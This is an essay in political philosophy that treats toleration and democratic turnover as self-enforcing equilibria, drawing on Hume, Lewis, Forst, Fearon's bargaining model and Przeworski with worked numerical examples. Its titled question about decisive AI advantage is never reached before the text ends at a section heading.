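# Toleration and democracy as self-enforcing equilibria, and what a decisive AI advantage would do to them

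## What does it mean for toleration to enforce itself?

Toleration is the practice of leaving other people free to live or believe in ways that one objects to and would prefer to stop. It became a central term of European political thought during the religious conflicts after the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants had to decide whether to keep fighting over doctrine or live next to people they believed to be damned. Philosophers have since defended it on many grounds, including that nobody can force another person to believe sincerely, that anyone may be mistaken about the truth, and that people are entitled to run their own lives. Another account explains toleration through power: each side leaves the other alone because either could make an attacker lose more than it gained. Such a peace needs no outside enforcer, because the parties' own incentives maintain it. David Hume's eighteenth-century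 theory of conventions, which are rules people follow because others do and because everyone gains, is an account of this kind, as is much modern work on why wars start and why defeated governments leave office.

### The practice and the attitude

Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Toleration* that a tolerant person objects to a belief or practice, has reasons to accept it that outweigh the objection without cancelling it, and recognises some limit to that acceptance. The objection distinguishes toleration from approval and indifference. The reasons for acceptance may be moral or religious, or merely pragmatic.

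The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?* (1996), separated the practice of toleration from the attitude. Seventeenth-century Holland treated its religious minorities more tolerantly than Spain did, but this difference in policy doesn't show what the Dutch thought. Some Europeans came out of the wars of religion doubting that anyone could know which church was right. Others concluded that God did not much mind how people worshipped, within broad Christian limits. Both groups would leave a dissenter alone, but neither had the attitude of toleration in the strict sense, because they no longer strongly disapproved of the dissenter's beliefs.

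For Williams, a person can strongly disapprove of others' views, think they should be free to hold and express them, and still not be tolerant. He imagines a man who leaves a rival group alone because he judges the balance of power between the two groups too delicate to risk imposing the correct view. "This is not toleration," Williams writes. The man believes only that constraining the group would be dangerous, while toleration requires believing that its members have a right not to be constrained.

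The person Williams does not count as tolerant is the one the account from power describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* is stricter still. Under its definition, an agent tolerates something only if he judges it negatively, has the power to suppress it, and deliberately refrains for reasons other than fear or self-interest. Two evenly matched sects may fail this test on both power and motive, because each is unsure it could crush the other and is afraid to try.

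Philosophers disagree about whether tolerating others requires being in a position of power. Forst (2019), in *Toleration, power and reason*, recalls a long argument with the political theorist Glen Newey, who held that it does. As a counterexample, Forst points out that people can be intolerant without power, as Ayatollah Khomeini was before the Iranian revolution. Williams thinks the word "toleration" suggests a stronger party and a weaker one because the usual question has been whether to use the law against a group, and only the stronger group can do that. But he says the attitude can exist just as well between equals.

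Williams's verdict means that toleration resting on power can't be called a virtue, but power can still explain why people behave tolerantly. A minority sect gets as much peace from a cautious neighbour as from a principled one for as long as the caution lasts. If the sect loses its strength, only the principled neighbour still has a reason to hold back.

Williams did not want the practice of toleration to rest on the attitude. He argued that a mixture of things supports toleration in liberal states: a wish to get on peaceably with fellow citizens, some ability to see how matters look to them, and a political sense of the harm coercion does. One reason he gives a majority that could impose its belief for holding back is that it would otherwise lose loyalty, cooperation and amicable relations. A minority can withhold these without weapons, so even in his account toleration depends partly on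 calculation.

### Coexistence and permission

*Toleration in Conflict* (Forst 2013) describes four conceptions of toleration, two of which differ chiefly in who holds power. In the coexistence conception, groups of roughly equal strength tolerate each other because they see that compromise serves them better than conflict. Each side keeps the truce only because the balance of power makes it worth keeping, an arrangement philosophers call a *modus vivendi*. Forst's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, between the Catholic and Lutheran powers of the Holy Roman Empire.

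In the permission conception an authority or a majority allows a minority to live by its own beliefs, provided that the minority accepts its inferior place. The stronger party sets the terms and can withdraw them. The Edict of Nantes, in which Henry IV of France let his Protestant subjects live in his kingdom without molestation, dates from 1598, and Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. (Forst's remaining conceptions, respect and esteem, rest on how citizens regard one another: as political equals, or as people whose way of life has some ethical worth.)

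Permission differs from coexistence in who can hurt whom, and how badly. The motive can be the same in both. A monarch may grant permission out of respect for conscience, but Forst notes that he may equally do it because fighting the minority would be too damaging, which is also why the equals in a coexistence hold back.

Forst thinks coexistence is a weak foundation for toleration, because once power shifts towards one group, that group loses its essential reason to be tolerant. On the weaker of his two readings, coexistence is a pause between exhausted enemies that lasts until one recovers faster than the other. On the stronger reading, adapted from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the groups submit to a supreme power that stays as neutral as possible between their creeds, and a legal order that everyone accepts lets stable cooperation develop. This is more durable, but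 it relies on a third party to punish breaches. Someone then has to explain why the third party stays neutral, and why whichever sect captures the government does not use it against the rest. Either the rulers have their own reasons to hold back, or somebody can punish them if they don't.

### Equilibrium and the capacity to resist

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party gains by changing its conduct while the others keep to theirs. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because a driver who alone switched to the right would be worse off. An equilibrium is self-enforcing when the parties' own incentives sustain it, without an outside power to punish breaches. If two firms perform a contract only because a court would otherwise fine them, the arrangement works but is not self-enforcing.

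In *Mill and Milquetoast*, the philosopher David Lewis (1989) illustrates self-enforcing toleration with an Inquisitor who hates cruelty and sincerely wants the best for mankind. The Inquisitor believes that heresy leads to eternal damnation and that it spreads by contact. The heretics think much the same of orthodoxy. If either side could win, its own beliefs would require it to try, since showing mercy would leave souls to be damned.

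Now suppose the two sides are about equally strong. Each would most like to suppress the other without being suppressed itself, but the other side will prevent that. If a side fears defeat enough, its second choice is mutual toleration, followed by the gamble of war and, last, tolerating an enemy who does not reciprocate. Under those preferences, "we tolerate you as long as you tolerate us" is an equilibrium, which Lewis calls a treaty of toleration whether or not anyone writes it down. The treaty needs no trust or honour, provided neither side can prepare in secret and strike by surprise.

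War is also an equilibrium, because a group gains nothing by holding its fire while the other side attacks. So two sides may both prefer toleration and still be stuck in a war, since neither can switch to toleration alone.

In Lewis's story, each side's capacity to resist deters the other. This capacity is the harm or loss that a party can impose on anyone who tries to suppress it. Arms are the obvious source. Strikes, refusal to serve in the army or the administration, and emigration are others, and they matter most to groups with no prospect of winning a battle. Mutual vulnerability means that each party can impose serious harm or loss on an attacker.

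Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought that nature had put all human beings in this condition. He granted that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. People are equal in this sense because anyone can be killed by anyone else, however much they differ in strength. Since the weak can kill the strong by forming alliances, this equality depends partly on numbers and organisation.

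Hobbes concluded from this premise that people so nearly equal all hope to get what they want, come to distrust one another, and end up at war unless a common power keeps them in awe. Lewis derives peace from a similar premise. Equal vulnerability alone therefore does not determine whether there is war or peace. The outcome also depends on how a fight compares, for each side, with what it has in peacetime.

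### A model of two groups

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tried to explain why states fight even though any war destroys something they could have shared. His model applies almost unchanged to two groups within one society.

The two groups, A and B, divide a stock worth 1, which stands for everything at issue between them: offices, property, places of worship and self-rule. In peacetime, the terms of toleration give A a share s and B the rest, 1 − s. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stock, and A wins with probability p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the stock.

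On average a fight gives A the whole stock p of the time and nothing the rest of the time, less the cost, which comes to p − cA. B's expected result is 1 − p − cB. A gains nothing by attacking as long as s is at least p − cA. B gains nothing as long as 1 − s is at least 1 − p − cB, and rearranging that gives s no greater than p + cB. Peace is therefore an equilibrium whenever

p − cA ≤ s ≤ p + cB.

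Because both costs are positive, the left end of this range is always below the right end, so there is some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting, however much they hate each other and however unequal they are. The range is cA + cB wide, which means that higher costs of fighting leave more room for agreement. The odds of victory determine where the range lies.

If two groups are evenly matched, with p = 0.5 and both costs at 0.2, each expects 0.3 from a fight, so neither has reason to fight at any s from 0.3 to 0.7. This is Fearon's illustration on a different scale. In his version, two players divide $100, and either can pay $20 to settle the division by an even chance at the whole sum, so neither should accept less than $30. At s = 0.6, B holds only 0.4, which gives it reason to complain but not to fight. At s = 0.8, B holds 0.2, less than it expects from a fight, so it fights.

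Now suppose A is much stronger, with p = 0.95 and cA down to 0.05 because A can win quickly, while cB stays at 0.2. A expects 0.90 from a fight and accepts nothing below that. The equal division that was secure before now gives A 0.40 less than attacking would. B expects 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 from a fight, which is worse than giving up everything without one, so the upper end of the range, 1.15, exceeds the whole stock. Peace holds for any s from 0.90 to 1, including s = 1, where B has nothing.

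Peace therefore requires terms that match the sides' relative strength, rather than equal strength. When the sides are equally strong, terms that would suit unequal sides lead to war, as in the balanced case, where B fights at s = 0.8. Unequal sides can live in peace on unequal terms. Lake and Wan argue in a 2025 essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) that the likely winner of a war should get the better deal, and that power affects who gains more in a settlement but not the probability of war. This holds at a single moment when both sides know the odds. If power shifts over time, a deal that suits both sides today may be worth breaking tomorrow.

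In this example, peace survives the loss of balance, but equal terms do not. B's share falls from between 0.3 and 0.7 to at most 0.10, a change that a count of battles would miss.

Rearranging the left-hand condition shows that the most B can hold without tempting A to attack is (1 − p) + cA, or B's chance of winning plus the damage B can do to A. This sum measures B's capacity to resist, and more of one part can make up for less of the other. An equal split is safe from A whenever cA is at least p − 0.5, so a group that would probably lose any fight can still keep half the stock if it can do enough damage to its opponent.

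| Case | p | cA | cB | Peace holds for s from | Most B can hold | Does an equal split hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| A stronger, B costly to suppress | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A stronger, B cheap to suppress | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.30 | No |
| A dominant | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.10 | No |

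The calculation assumes that B resists every attack, which may not hold in the last row. If A simply seized B's remaining 0.10, B would get nothing by giving in and −0.15 by fighting, so a calculating B would give in. A could then take the 0.10 without losing even the 0.05. The capacity to resist protects a group only if others believe that the group would use it. In the first three rows, B's threat to resist is believable because B expects more than zero from fighting. In the last row, it is not believable unless anger, honour or faith would make B's members fight at a loss.

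Forst's two conceptions fall at opposite ends of the table. The evenly matched groups coexist. Each could attack but prefers not to, and each puts up with something it would like to stop. In the bottom row only A can tolerate anyone. B endures A because it has no choice, and Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not count powerless endurance as toleration. Whatever A leaves to B is permission, which lasts as long as A likes. Williams would add that the absence of conflict does nothing to make A's rule legitimate. Rulers who claim authority over people owe them some account of why they may constrain them, and rulers who have none to offer treat those people as enemies, as the Spartans treated the helots they had subjugated.

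### What the model leaves out

In the model, both groups agree about p, but real groups often don't. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.3, and each group's cost of fighting is 0.2. A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no terms satisfy both, although many would if both groups knew the true value of p, whatever it was. In general, no agreement is possible once A's estimate of p exceeds B's by more than cA + cB.

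Fearon points out that ignorance cannot fully explain why the sides fight, because they could share what they know beforehand. But each side gets better terms by appearing stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can trust what the other says. This matters particularly for toleration, because much of a minority's capacity to resist consists of things nobody can count in advance, such as how many of its members would go to prison rather than conform.

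The model also assumes that the groups can divide the stock as finely as they like, but a throne or a doctrine seems harder to divide. If B can only keep its whole faith or lose it, s must be 0 or 1. Neither value lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the evenly matched groups fight. The dominant A of the second example can still get peace by taking everything, because s = 1 falls within its range. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. The parties can add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. He concedes that nobody proposed alternating kings when a quarrel over the Spanish succession set off the Franco-Prussian War, but he blames the conventions and domestic politics of the time more than any inherent indivisibility of the throne.

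Lewis's Inquisitor finds a middle outcome even for salvation, which seems the hardest case because a believer cannot take cash for a soul. He counts souls across a whole population, and under toleration the two creeds compete, so some souls are saved and others are lost. But toleration cannot prevent enough bloodshed to matter to him. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake, so they shrink as the stakes grow. If the stock becomes ten times as valuable and the bloodshed stays the same, costs of 0.2 become 0.02, and the bargaining range for two equally strong sides narrows from 0.3–0.7 to 0.48–0.52. The Inquisitor considers damnation infinitely worse than any earthly evil, so the costs are effectively zero and the range shrinks to a single point.

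He can still have a different reason for peace. Lewis's condition is that each side would mind falling from toleration to defeat more than it would enjoy rising from toleration to victory. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and Fearon shows that it opens a range of acceptable settlements even when war itself does no damage. Suppose that each side values a share at its square root, so that half the stock is worth about 0.71 of the whole. Fighting such a war at even odds is then worth 0.5, the same as a certain quarter of the stock. Any s from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore holds, because it leaves each side at least a quarter. The deeper the religious quarrel, the more peace depends on the fear of losing everything, which gives no reason for peace to a zealot who would gladly stake everything on one battle.

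The model treats A and B as if each were a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside the possibility that leaders collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he calls it very important in practice. If A's leaders bear only 0.05 of the group's 0.2 cost, they will refuse any share below 0.45, whereas the group as a whole would accept 0.30. Divisions within the other group matter too. Williams observes that people often misrepresent minority groups as consisting entirely of fanatics or disloyal secessionists. A majority that believes this will see no point in offering terms, even when most of the minority would accept them.

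The simple story includes no moral reasons for holding back, and in this respect it fits existing liberal societies badly. Lewis lists the mismatches himself. His Inquisitor would stamp out a heresy while it was still small, whereas people in tolerant countries protect minorities of one, put up with those who openly reject toleration, and rarely work out how a war would go before deciding to leave their neighbours alone. Many of them believe that others have rights, and some philosophers would consider that belief enough to explain their toleration.

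Lewis tries to recover these habits without appealing to rights. His factions still pursue only the greatest good of mankind, each as it sees it. Because the many factions grow, shrink, split and merge, a separate treaty between each pair would break down in confusion over who was protected from whom. One loose treaty that covers everybody is easier to keep, and each exception to it, even one that leaves only the weak unprotected, gives people reason to doubt the rest. People who live under such a treaty for long enough stop calculating what they lose by tolerating others and become tolerant by habit. The argument assumes that the factions' fortunes change and are hard to judge. If everyone knew that a particular group was weak and would stay weak, excluding it would cause little confusion, and the treaty could survive among the rest.

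## Why did Hume think restraint depends on the other side's power to resist?

People don't have to sign Lewis's treaty of toleration, and those who live under it long enough keep it out of habit. Hume had described the same pattern 250 years earlier, for property instead of religion. He wanted to explain why people who care mostly about themselves and their families leave strangers' goods alone, and why they come to feel that they ought to. His explanation relies on each person gaining from the others' restraint. It led him to conclude that nobody owes justice to creatures with no power to resist, which has troubled readers ever since.

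### How a rule grows without a promise

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that morality must come from feeling, because morality moves people to act and reason alone never does. Justice is hard to explain this way. Parents naturally love their children, but no natural feeling would lead an honest man to return a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", an act that, taken alone, leaves the public worse off.

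His explanation starts from what people can take from one another. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and an attacker who injures someone's body gets no use from the injury. But a thief can carry off possessions undamaged and enjoy them, and there are never enough to satisfy everyone. Hume doesn't think people are wholly selfish, since he says most men spend more on their wives and children than on themselves. But loyalty to family sets families against each other almost as surely as selfishness would. Possessions are therefore insecure, which threatens everything people gain by living together, such as combined strength, specialised work and help in bad times.

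Suppose two neighbours each see that they would gain by leaving the other's goods alone, provided the other did the same. Once each knows that the other sees this too, both have a reason to begin. Neither has made a promise, and the rule could not have started with one, because Hume thinks promising is itself a convention. He compares them to two men who row a boat together without having promised to. The rule spreads slowly, as people suffer from breaking it and grow more confident that others will keep it. He thinks languages and money developed in the same way.

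This process leaves people as greedy as before. Hume thinks no other passion, including kindness to strangers, is strong enough to hold greed back. Greedy people restrain themselves because they expect to get more from a settled society than from a free-for-all.

The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, restates the account as four conditions. A rule is a convention in Hume's sense if everyone follows it, everyone expects everyone else to follow it, each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and everyone would rather have all follow it than have no rule. These conditions must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows they hold and knows that the others know it.

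The conditions about expecting and preferring conformity make the rule an equilibrium, but a convention requires more, since the war between Lewis's two sects was also an equilibrium. The comparison with having no rule excludes the war, because nobody is better off in it than in a free-for-all.

Even a rule of total surrender would pass this test. In the model of two groups, a dominant A and a hopeless B both do better if B hands over everything than if they fight. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, whose book *Strategic Justice* (2018) Sugden is discussing, imagines the free-for-all as one in which people lack even prudence. The worse the alternative looks, the more lopsided a rule can be and still count as benefiting everyone.

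### How the rule becomes a duty

In a small group, people can see how theft harms the group. In a nation the harm is remote, and Hume thinks people reliably prefer a small benefit now to a large one later. They also see others cheat and don't want to be the only ones who hold back. So although self-interest can start the convention against theft, it can't sustain it alone in a large society.

In the second stage of his theory, Hume argues that the sense of duty comes from sympathy with the public interest, which makes people approve of keeping the rules that self-interest created. People who overlook the harm their own injustice does rarely overlook it when they are the victims. Even when an injustice is too distant to affect them, they share the victims' uneasiness by sympathy, and Hume thinks that to call conduct vicious is to express this kind of uneasiness. They come to judge themselves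 the same way, partly because they sympathise with what others think of them. Politicians encourage this sense of duty with praise and blame, parents teach it to small children, and anyone who wants to be trusted has a reputation to protect.

Sugden gives resentment a larger role. When people have good reason to expect others to follow a rule, they resent deliberate and harmful breaches of it, and bystanders who follow the rule share their resentment. Even a weak victim's anger can therefore have consequences for the wrongdoer if other people share it.

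Hume does not expect these feelings to be enough. He describes sympathy as "too weak to controul our passions", and says that large societies need magistrates with an immediate interest in enforcing the rules. Rights still depend on somebody's ability to resist, because the magistrates must be restrained too. Hume leaves this to their subjects, who may resist a ruler whose oppression has become intolerable. In a mixed government such as Britain's, where king and parliament share power, each part must also be able to defend its share against the others, because Hume considers "a right without a remedy" an absurdity.

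### The creatures who cannot make us feel their resentment

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. He considers cases where the conditions that make it useful are missing. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to divide it into private property. If everyone loved others as much as themselves, nobody would need rules against taking. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people take what they need to survive, and nobody calls them thieves. Enemies at war suspend justice between them because neither side gains from observing it any longer.

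Then he imagines a rational species living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that it could not resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they behaved. The laws of humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever their masters wanted. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," Hume writes, and human compassion is the only check on how people treat them. He denies that such a relationship would count as society.

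Hume's view follows directly from his account in the *Treatise*, in which I leave my neighbour's goods alone in exchange for his leaving mine alone. The creatures Hume imagines could never take anything from their masters, so a master would gain no safety by respecting their property. Hume is describing permission toleration applied to property.

Hume says that human beings stand in this relation to animals. He says Europeans were so superior to the people he calls "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" implies that the Europeans were wrong. Hume doesn't explain whether they misjudged the Native Americans' strength or what their own superior strength allowed. Sugden finds it hard to tell how Hume would have defended the claim that their conduct was unjust as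 well as inhumane.

Hume's other example is women. He says that men in many nations keep women in something like slavery and deny them property, and that men everywhere are physically strong enough to do this if they stay united. In his account, women usually break that unity by winning over individual men with charm and persuasion, and so come to share in the rights of society. The explanation is patronising, but it identifies a way for a weaker group to protect itself without winning a fight, which is to divide the stronger group.

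Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), thinks the position of women prompted the whole passage. In the *Treatise*, Hume doesn't mention equality of power as a condition of justice, but he does describe the duties of chastity that convention imposed on women. Baier suggests that writing about those duties led him to wonder whether women were really parties to such conventions. She also points out a gap in his reasoning. Children have no say in the rules adults make, yet those rules can give them rights, so having no say in a convention doesn't by itself put anyone outside its protection. She therefore reads Hume charitably, as meaning that the weak cannot count on the strong to include them.

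### Does this abandon the powerless?

Philosophers call the background conditions under which justice applies the "circumstances of justice", a phrase John Rawls popularised. The usual list, which most writers attribute to Hume, is moderate scarcity, limited benevolence and rough equality of power. Ian Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, traces the main complaint about equality of power from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid to Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum. The complaint is that justice exists partly to protect the weak from the strong, so great inequality ought to make it more urgent. Buchanan considers people who contribute nothing to a cooperative scheme. If justice is only a bargain for mutual advantage, he asks, what would stop the contributors from using them in experiments on pain, or slaughtering them for food?

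Hume's answer to that question is humanity. Sugden builds his defence of Hume on it, and argues that Hume was doing psychology. Hume used "justice" as the customary name for rules about property and promises, and asked what causes people to feel bound by them. Sugden therefore thinks that critics such as Vanderschraaf mistake what kind of theory Hume offers. Vanderschraaf's "vulnerability objection" is that a theory which denies the benefits of justice to people who can't contribute is no proper account of justice. Other moral feelings have other causes. A father's duty to look after his children doesn't come from convention, and Hume shows no sign of thinking it less strict than the duty to repay a debt. He also thought the rich had a moral obligation to share with people in need.

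This clears Hume of saying that people may do as they like to the powerless, but it doesn't show how the powerless are likely to be treated. The *Treatise* bases its theory of property on the premise that kindness is too weak to stop people taking strangers' goods. In the *Enquiry*, kindness is the only protection the weak creatures have. Hume's own example isn't reassuring either, since he says the Europeans in America abandoned humanity along with justice.

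In *The Circumstances of Justice* (2010), Hope argues against Barry and Nussbaum that Hume's background conditions for justice do not include an idea of justice as mutual advantage. For Hope, those conditions are facts about the world that no plausible theory of justice can wish away. John Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, limits mutual advantage to the part of Hume's theory that explains how property and promising began. He rejects the inference that Hume excluded disabled people from justice or excused the seizure of aboriginal land. The two-stage structure of the *Treatise* supports Salter, because in the second stage people approve of justice without working out what they gain from each person it protects. The passage about the creatures is harder to reconcile with his reading, because there Hume says outright that justice would not restrain their masters.

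Cruise reads that passage differently and thinks Hume requires interdependence rather than equal strength. Immediately after the weak creatures, Hume imagines beings who need nobody and so also have no use for justice, which suggests that the two cases are opposite extremes of dependence. Hume also places animals outside justice, even though many are stronger than people. On Cruise's reading, the weak creatures fall outside justice because we could gain nothing from dealing with them, though they could gain from dealing with us.

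Hume's creatures could be very useful, since they can obey orders and have possessions that others covet. This doesn't protect them, because their masters can take what they want by command. Interdependence restrains the strong only if the weak can withhold what they contribute. A free craftsman can do so by stopping work or leaving, but a skilled slave under perfect control can't, however much he contributes. Hume's remark about resentment fits this account better than one based on strength or usefulness alone, because the creatures have no way to make their masters worse off.

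(Reid thought the remark circular, as Cruise notes. To resent something is to feel unjustly treated, so resentment can't help to explain how justice began. Sugden's version largely escapes this, because his resentment needs only a disappointed expectation and a deliberate harm.)

### Restraint without equal strength

Vanderschraaf, in *The circumstances of justice* (2006), argues that the usual list of conditions for justice is neither sufficient nor necessary. Two people can be roughly equal, moderately selfish and short of goods, and still have no justice between them, if they are in Hobbes's state of nature or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. He replaces the list with two conditions. First, the situation must have several stable outcomes, in each of which a party that deviated alone would do worse and at least one party gets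 less than it would most like. Second, the parties must know that everyone is rational and is keeping to one of these outcomes in which nobody gets their favourite result. On this view, justice is a practice in which everyone gives something up and everyone gains. *The Circumstances of Justice*, the corresponding chapter of *Strategic Justice*, adds that the parties produce a shared surplus and that each contributor risks being let down.

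The definition no longer requires rough equality, so very unequal parties can qualify. But a party that could take everything from its only neighbour without losing anything can't qualify, because nothing would make it settle for less than its favourite outcome.

In *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, Andreou (2017) reaches a similar result by different reasoning. She argues that rules restraining what people may claim can benefit all sides even if they are not roughly equal in power, and even if their aims do not conflict. A strong party might gain from such a rule if restraint leads the weaker side to produce more. Suppose tenants grow 100 sacks of grain when they expect to keep half, but only 30 when their lord takes everything. He therefore gets 50 sacks by taking half and only 30 by taking everything. He could get all 100 by promising to take half and then breaking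 his promise, but only once, because the tenants would plant less the following year. The tenants could never beat his soldiers, but their power to plant less gives them some protection.

People who can't withhold anything are the real test. Sugden modelled a practice from some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for anyone too ill to work. In each round of his game, one worker falls sick at random and the others choose whether to contribute. A worker who refuses a contribution he owes loses his "good standing" and gets no help until he contributes again. Vanderschraaf later added members who fall sick as often as anyone but can never contribute. In Sugden's version of this expanded game, those members always count as in good standing, and the rule remains a stable convention if there aren't too many of them.

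Able workers can have a selfish reason to support each other but not those who can never contribute. Suppose there are ten workers, two of whom can never contribute, and one of the ten falls sick each round. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick person. In any round, an able worker has a one-in-ten chance of receiving seven contributions, worth 21, and a nine-in-ten chance of paying 1, so he gains 1.2 on average. If he refuses to pay, he saves 1 but loses his cover for the next round, which is worth 2.1 on average, so no able worker gains by dropping out alone unless the group will probably break up first. But if the eight able workers cut off the other two, each would pay in only seven rounds out of ten, and his average gain would rise to 1.4.

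Each able worker helps the two vulnerable members in order to stay in good standing with the other seven, so the two are safe from any one worker but not from all eight acting together. Vanderschraaf takes the result to show that duties to the vulnerable can be part of justice as mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees, because two self-interested people would never begin such an exchange if only one of them could help. He thinks the vulnerable are included later. People may stretch the rule "everyone who is well contributes" into "everyone who is well contributes if they can", or may think it inhumane to refuse insurance to someone who can't contribute through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule exists, each worker has a selfish reason to follow it. Sugden doesn't see why it matters whether anyone calls this justice.

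### From property to toleration

According to *Hume's low road to toleration*, Hume rejected several familiar Enlightenment theories and traced the growth of English toleration to religious enthusiasm, the fervent kind of faith whose beliefs he thought unstable. He did not explain it by a balance between sects, so applying his account of property to toleration extends his theory, and only part of that account carries over easily.

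Hume argues that a society that tried to give the most property to the most virtuous would fall apart, because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates their own. He mentions the fanatics of the English civil wars who believed that only the saints should inherit the earth, and says that magistrates rightly treat such people like common robbers. The same reasoning applies to a rule that the true religion should prevail, since each sect would claim that its own religion is the true one. A workable rule has to ignore which sect is right, just as the rule of property ignores whether the owner is a miser.

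The goods at stake in religious conflict fit Hume's account less well. A thief wants his victim's possessions, but a persecutor wants the heretic's beliefs gone. Churches, schools and offices can change hands like property, so a truce over them could develop as Hume describes. His argument is harder to extend to beliefs because it relies on greed. A greedy man can see that he will own more in a peaceful society, while a zealot may see only more heresy there, which is the difficulty Lewis's Inquisitor faced. Hume's convention works best between sects whose members also want to trade, farm and bring up families, and would lose all that in a religious war.

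Suppose such a truce has lasted, and sympathy and education have turned it into a duty. If one sect then loses its power to resist, will the other still feel bound? In the *Treatise*, Hume considers a parallel case, the duty to obey a government that has become a tyranny. Obeying no longer serves the subjects' interest, so interest no longer gives them a reason to obey: "The cause ceases; the effect must cease also." He immediately adds that this maxim is false of moral duty, because people keep following rules even where their original reasons for adopting them no longer apply.

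His clearest example is the sexual code of his day. Society demanded chastity of women, he thought, so that men could be confident which children were theirs, yet it demanded the same of women too old to have children. It was much more lenient with men, because the difference between the sexes was too obvious to miss. Duties also weaken when the interest behind them is weak. Princes may break a treaty on slighter grounds than private people may a promise, because states need one another less than individuals do. The duty to obey lapses under a tyrant, since history contains so many bad rulers that people have formed a general rule that allows the exception.

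On this account, a duty of toleration should survive a minority's decline if the decline is gradual or hard to see, or if the minority is hard to separate from the others the rule protects. But if one identifiable group is conspicuously and lastingly weak, that is the kind of case for which Hume thought people learn to make an exception. The feeling behind the duty would also be weaker, because bystanders condemn injustice partly for endangering the peace of society. Persecuting a helpless group may not endanger that peace, which leaves only their sympathy with the victims.

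Even a duty that survives has to be taught to each new generation. Hume says parents teach their children honesty because they notice that honest people are more useful to themselves and others. Once nobody has anything to gain from tolerating a group, parents have less reason to teach their children to tolerate it. Adults who grew up with the rule may keep it all their lives, and others may follow it for as long as they fear those adults' disapproval.

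## Why do the losers of an election obey, and the winners hold another?

A government that loses an election usually still commands the army, the police and the treasury. It hands them to people it has spent months calling unfit to govern, because more voters chose them. The new government then lets the old one compete to win power back a few years later. Hobbes wanted a supreme power to keep rival groups from fighting, but his solution doesn't explain why a group that captures that power ever gives it up.

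In the opening chapter of *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski proposed that the losers of an election obey when they expect to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting over the last one. They can expect this if the rules are predictable but the results are not, because they may then win a later one. This explanation puts little weight on politicians' respect for the rules. It fits his definition of democracy in the same chapter as "a system in which parties lose elections". Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, explained the argument in 2023.

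### A coin toss for the government

Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), replaces elections with the toss of a possibly biased coin. The government stays on heads and leaves on tails. The winners take as much as the constitution allows and toss the same coin again when their term ends, while the losers accept what remains. Since nobody votes, a government can't earn another term by governing well. Przeworski removes that incentive to see whether taking turns could keep the peace without it.

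He thinks a coin toss could work if both sides expect more from it than from a fight. The losers compare waiting for the next toss with rebelling now, while the winners compare holding another toss with refusing to leave office and facing violent resistance.

Suppose two parties compete for a stock that pays 1 a year. Both value each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, so all the income from now on is worth 10. A fair coin toss decides each year's election, and the winner takes 0.6 and the loser 0.4. From next year on, each party can expect 0.5 a year, which is worth 4.5 today. Democracy is therefore worth 5.1 to the party in office (0.6 + 4.5) and 4.9 to the party out of it (0.4 + 4.5). Neither party wants to fight for permanent control, because a fight that costs each of them 2 and gives each an even chance of winning is worth only 3 (0.5 × 10 − 2).

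Losing a toss does little harm here because another comes next year and the winner leaves the loser a substantial share. Even a party that lost every toss would collect 0.4 a year, worth 4 in all, and would still obey because a fight is worth only 3. If winners took 0.9 instead, a permanent loser would have only 1 in all and would rebel. A party would then obey only if it expected to win at least 28 per cent of the tosses. Limits on what winners can take and a fair chance of winning can partly substitute for each other.

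Przeworski doesn't think a constitution has to fix these terms in advance. Even incumbents who can choose their own share, or raise their odds of winning the next election, may hold back if a rebellion would do enough damage to both sides. They would then hold back for the same reason that Lewis's two sects keep their truce.

Obedience can unravel because it depends on what each side expects. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump invaded the US Capitol after he lost the presidential election. Good Authority describes how a Democratic leader might reason afterwards. If Republicans would rig the system once back in power, Democrats have less reason to follow the rules, and any rule they break confirms Republican suspicions. In the example with winners taking 0.9, a losing party that expects fair tosses values obedience at 4.6. If it believes it will never win again, that value drops to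 1, and fighting, which is worth 3, looks better.

### Why not just divide the spoils?

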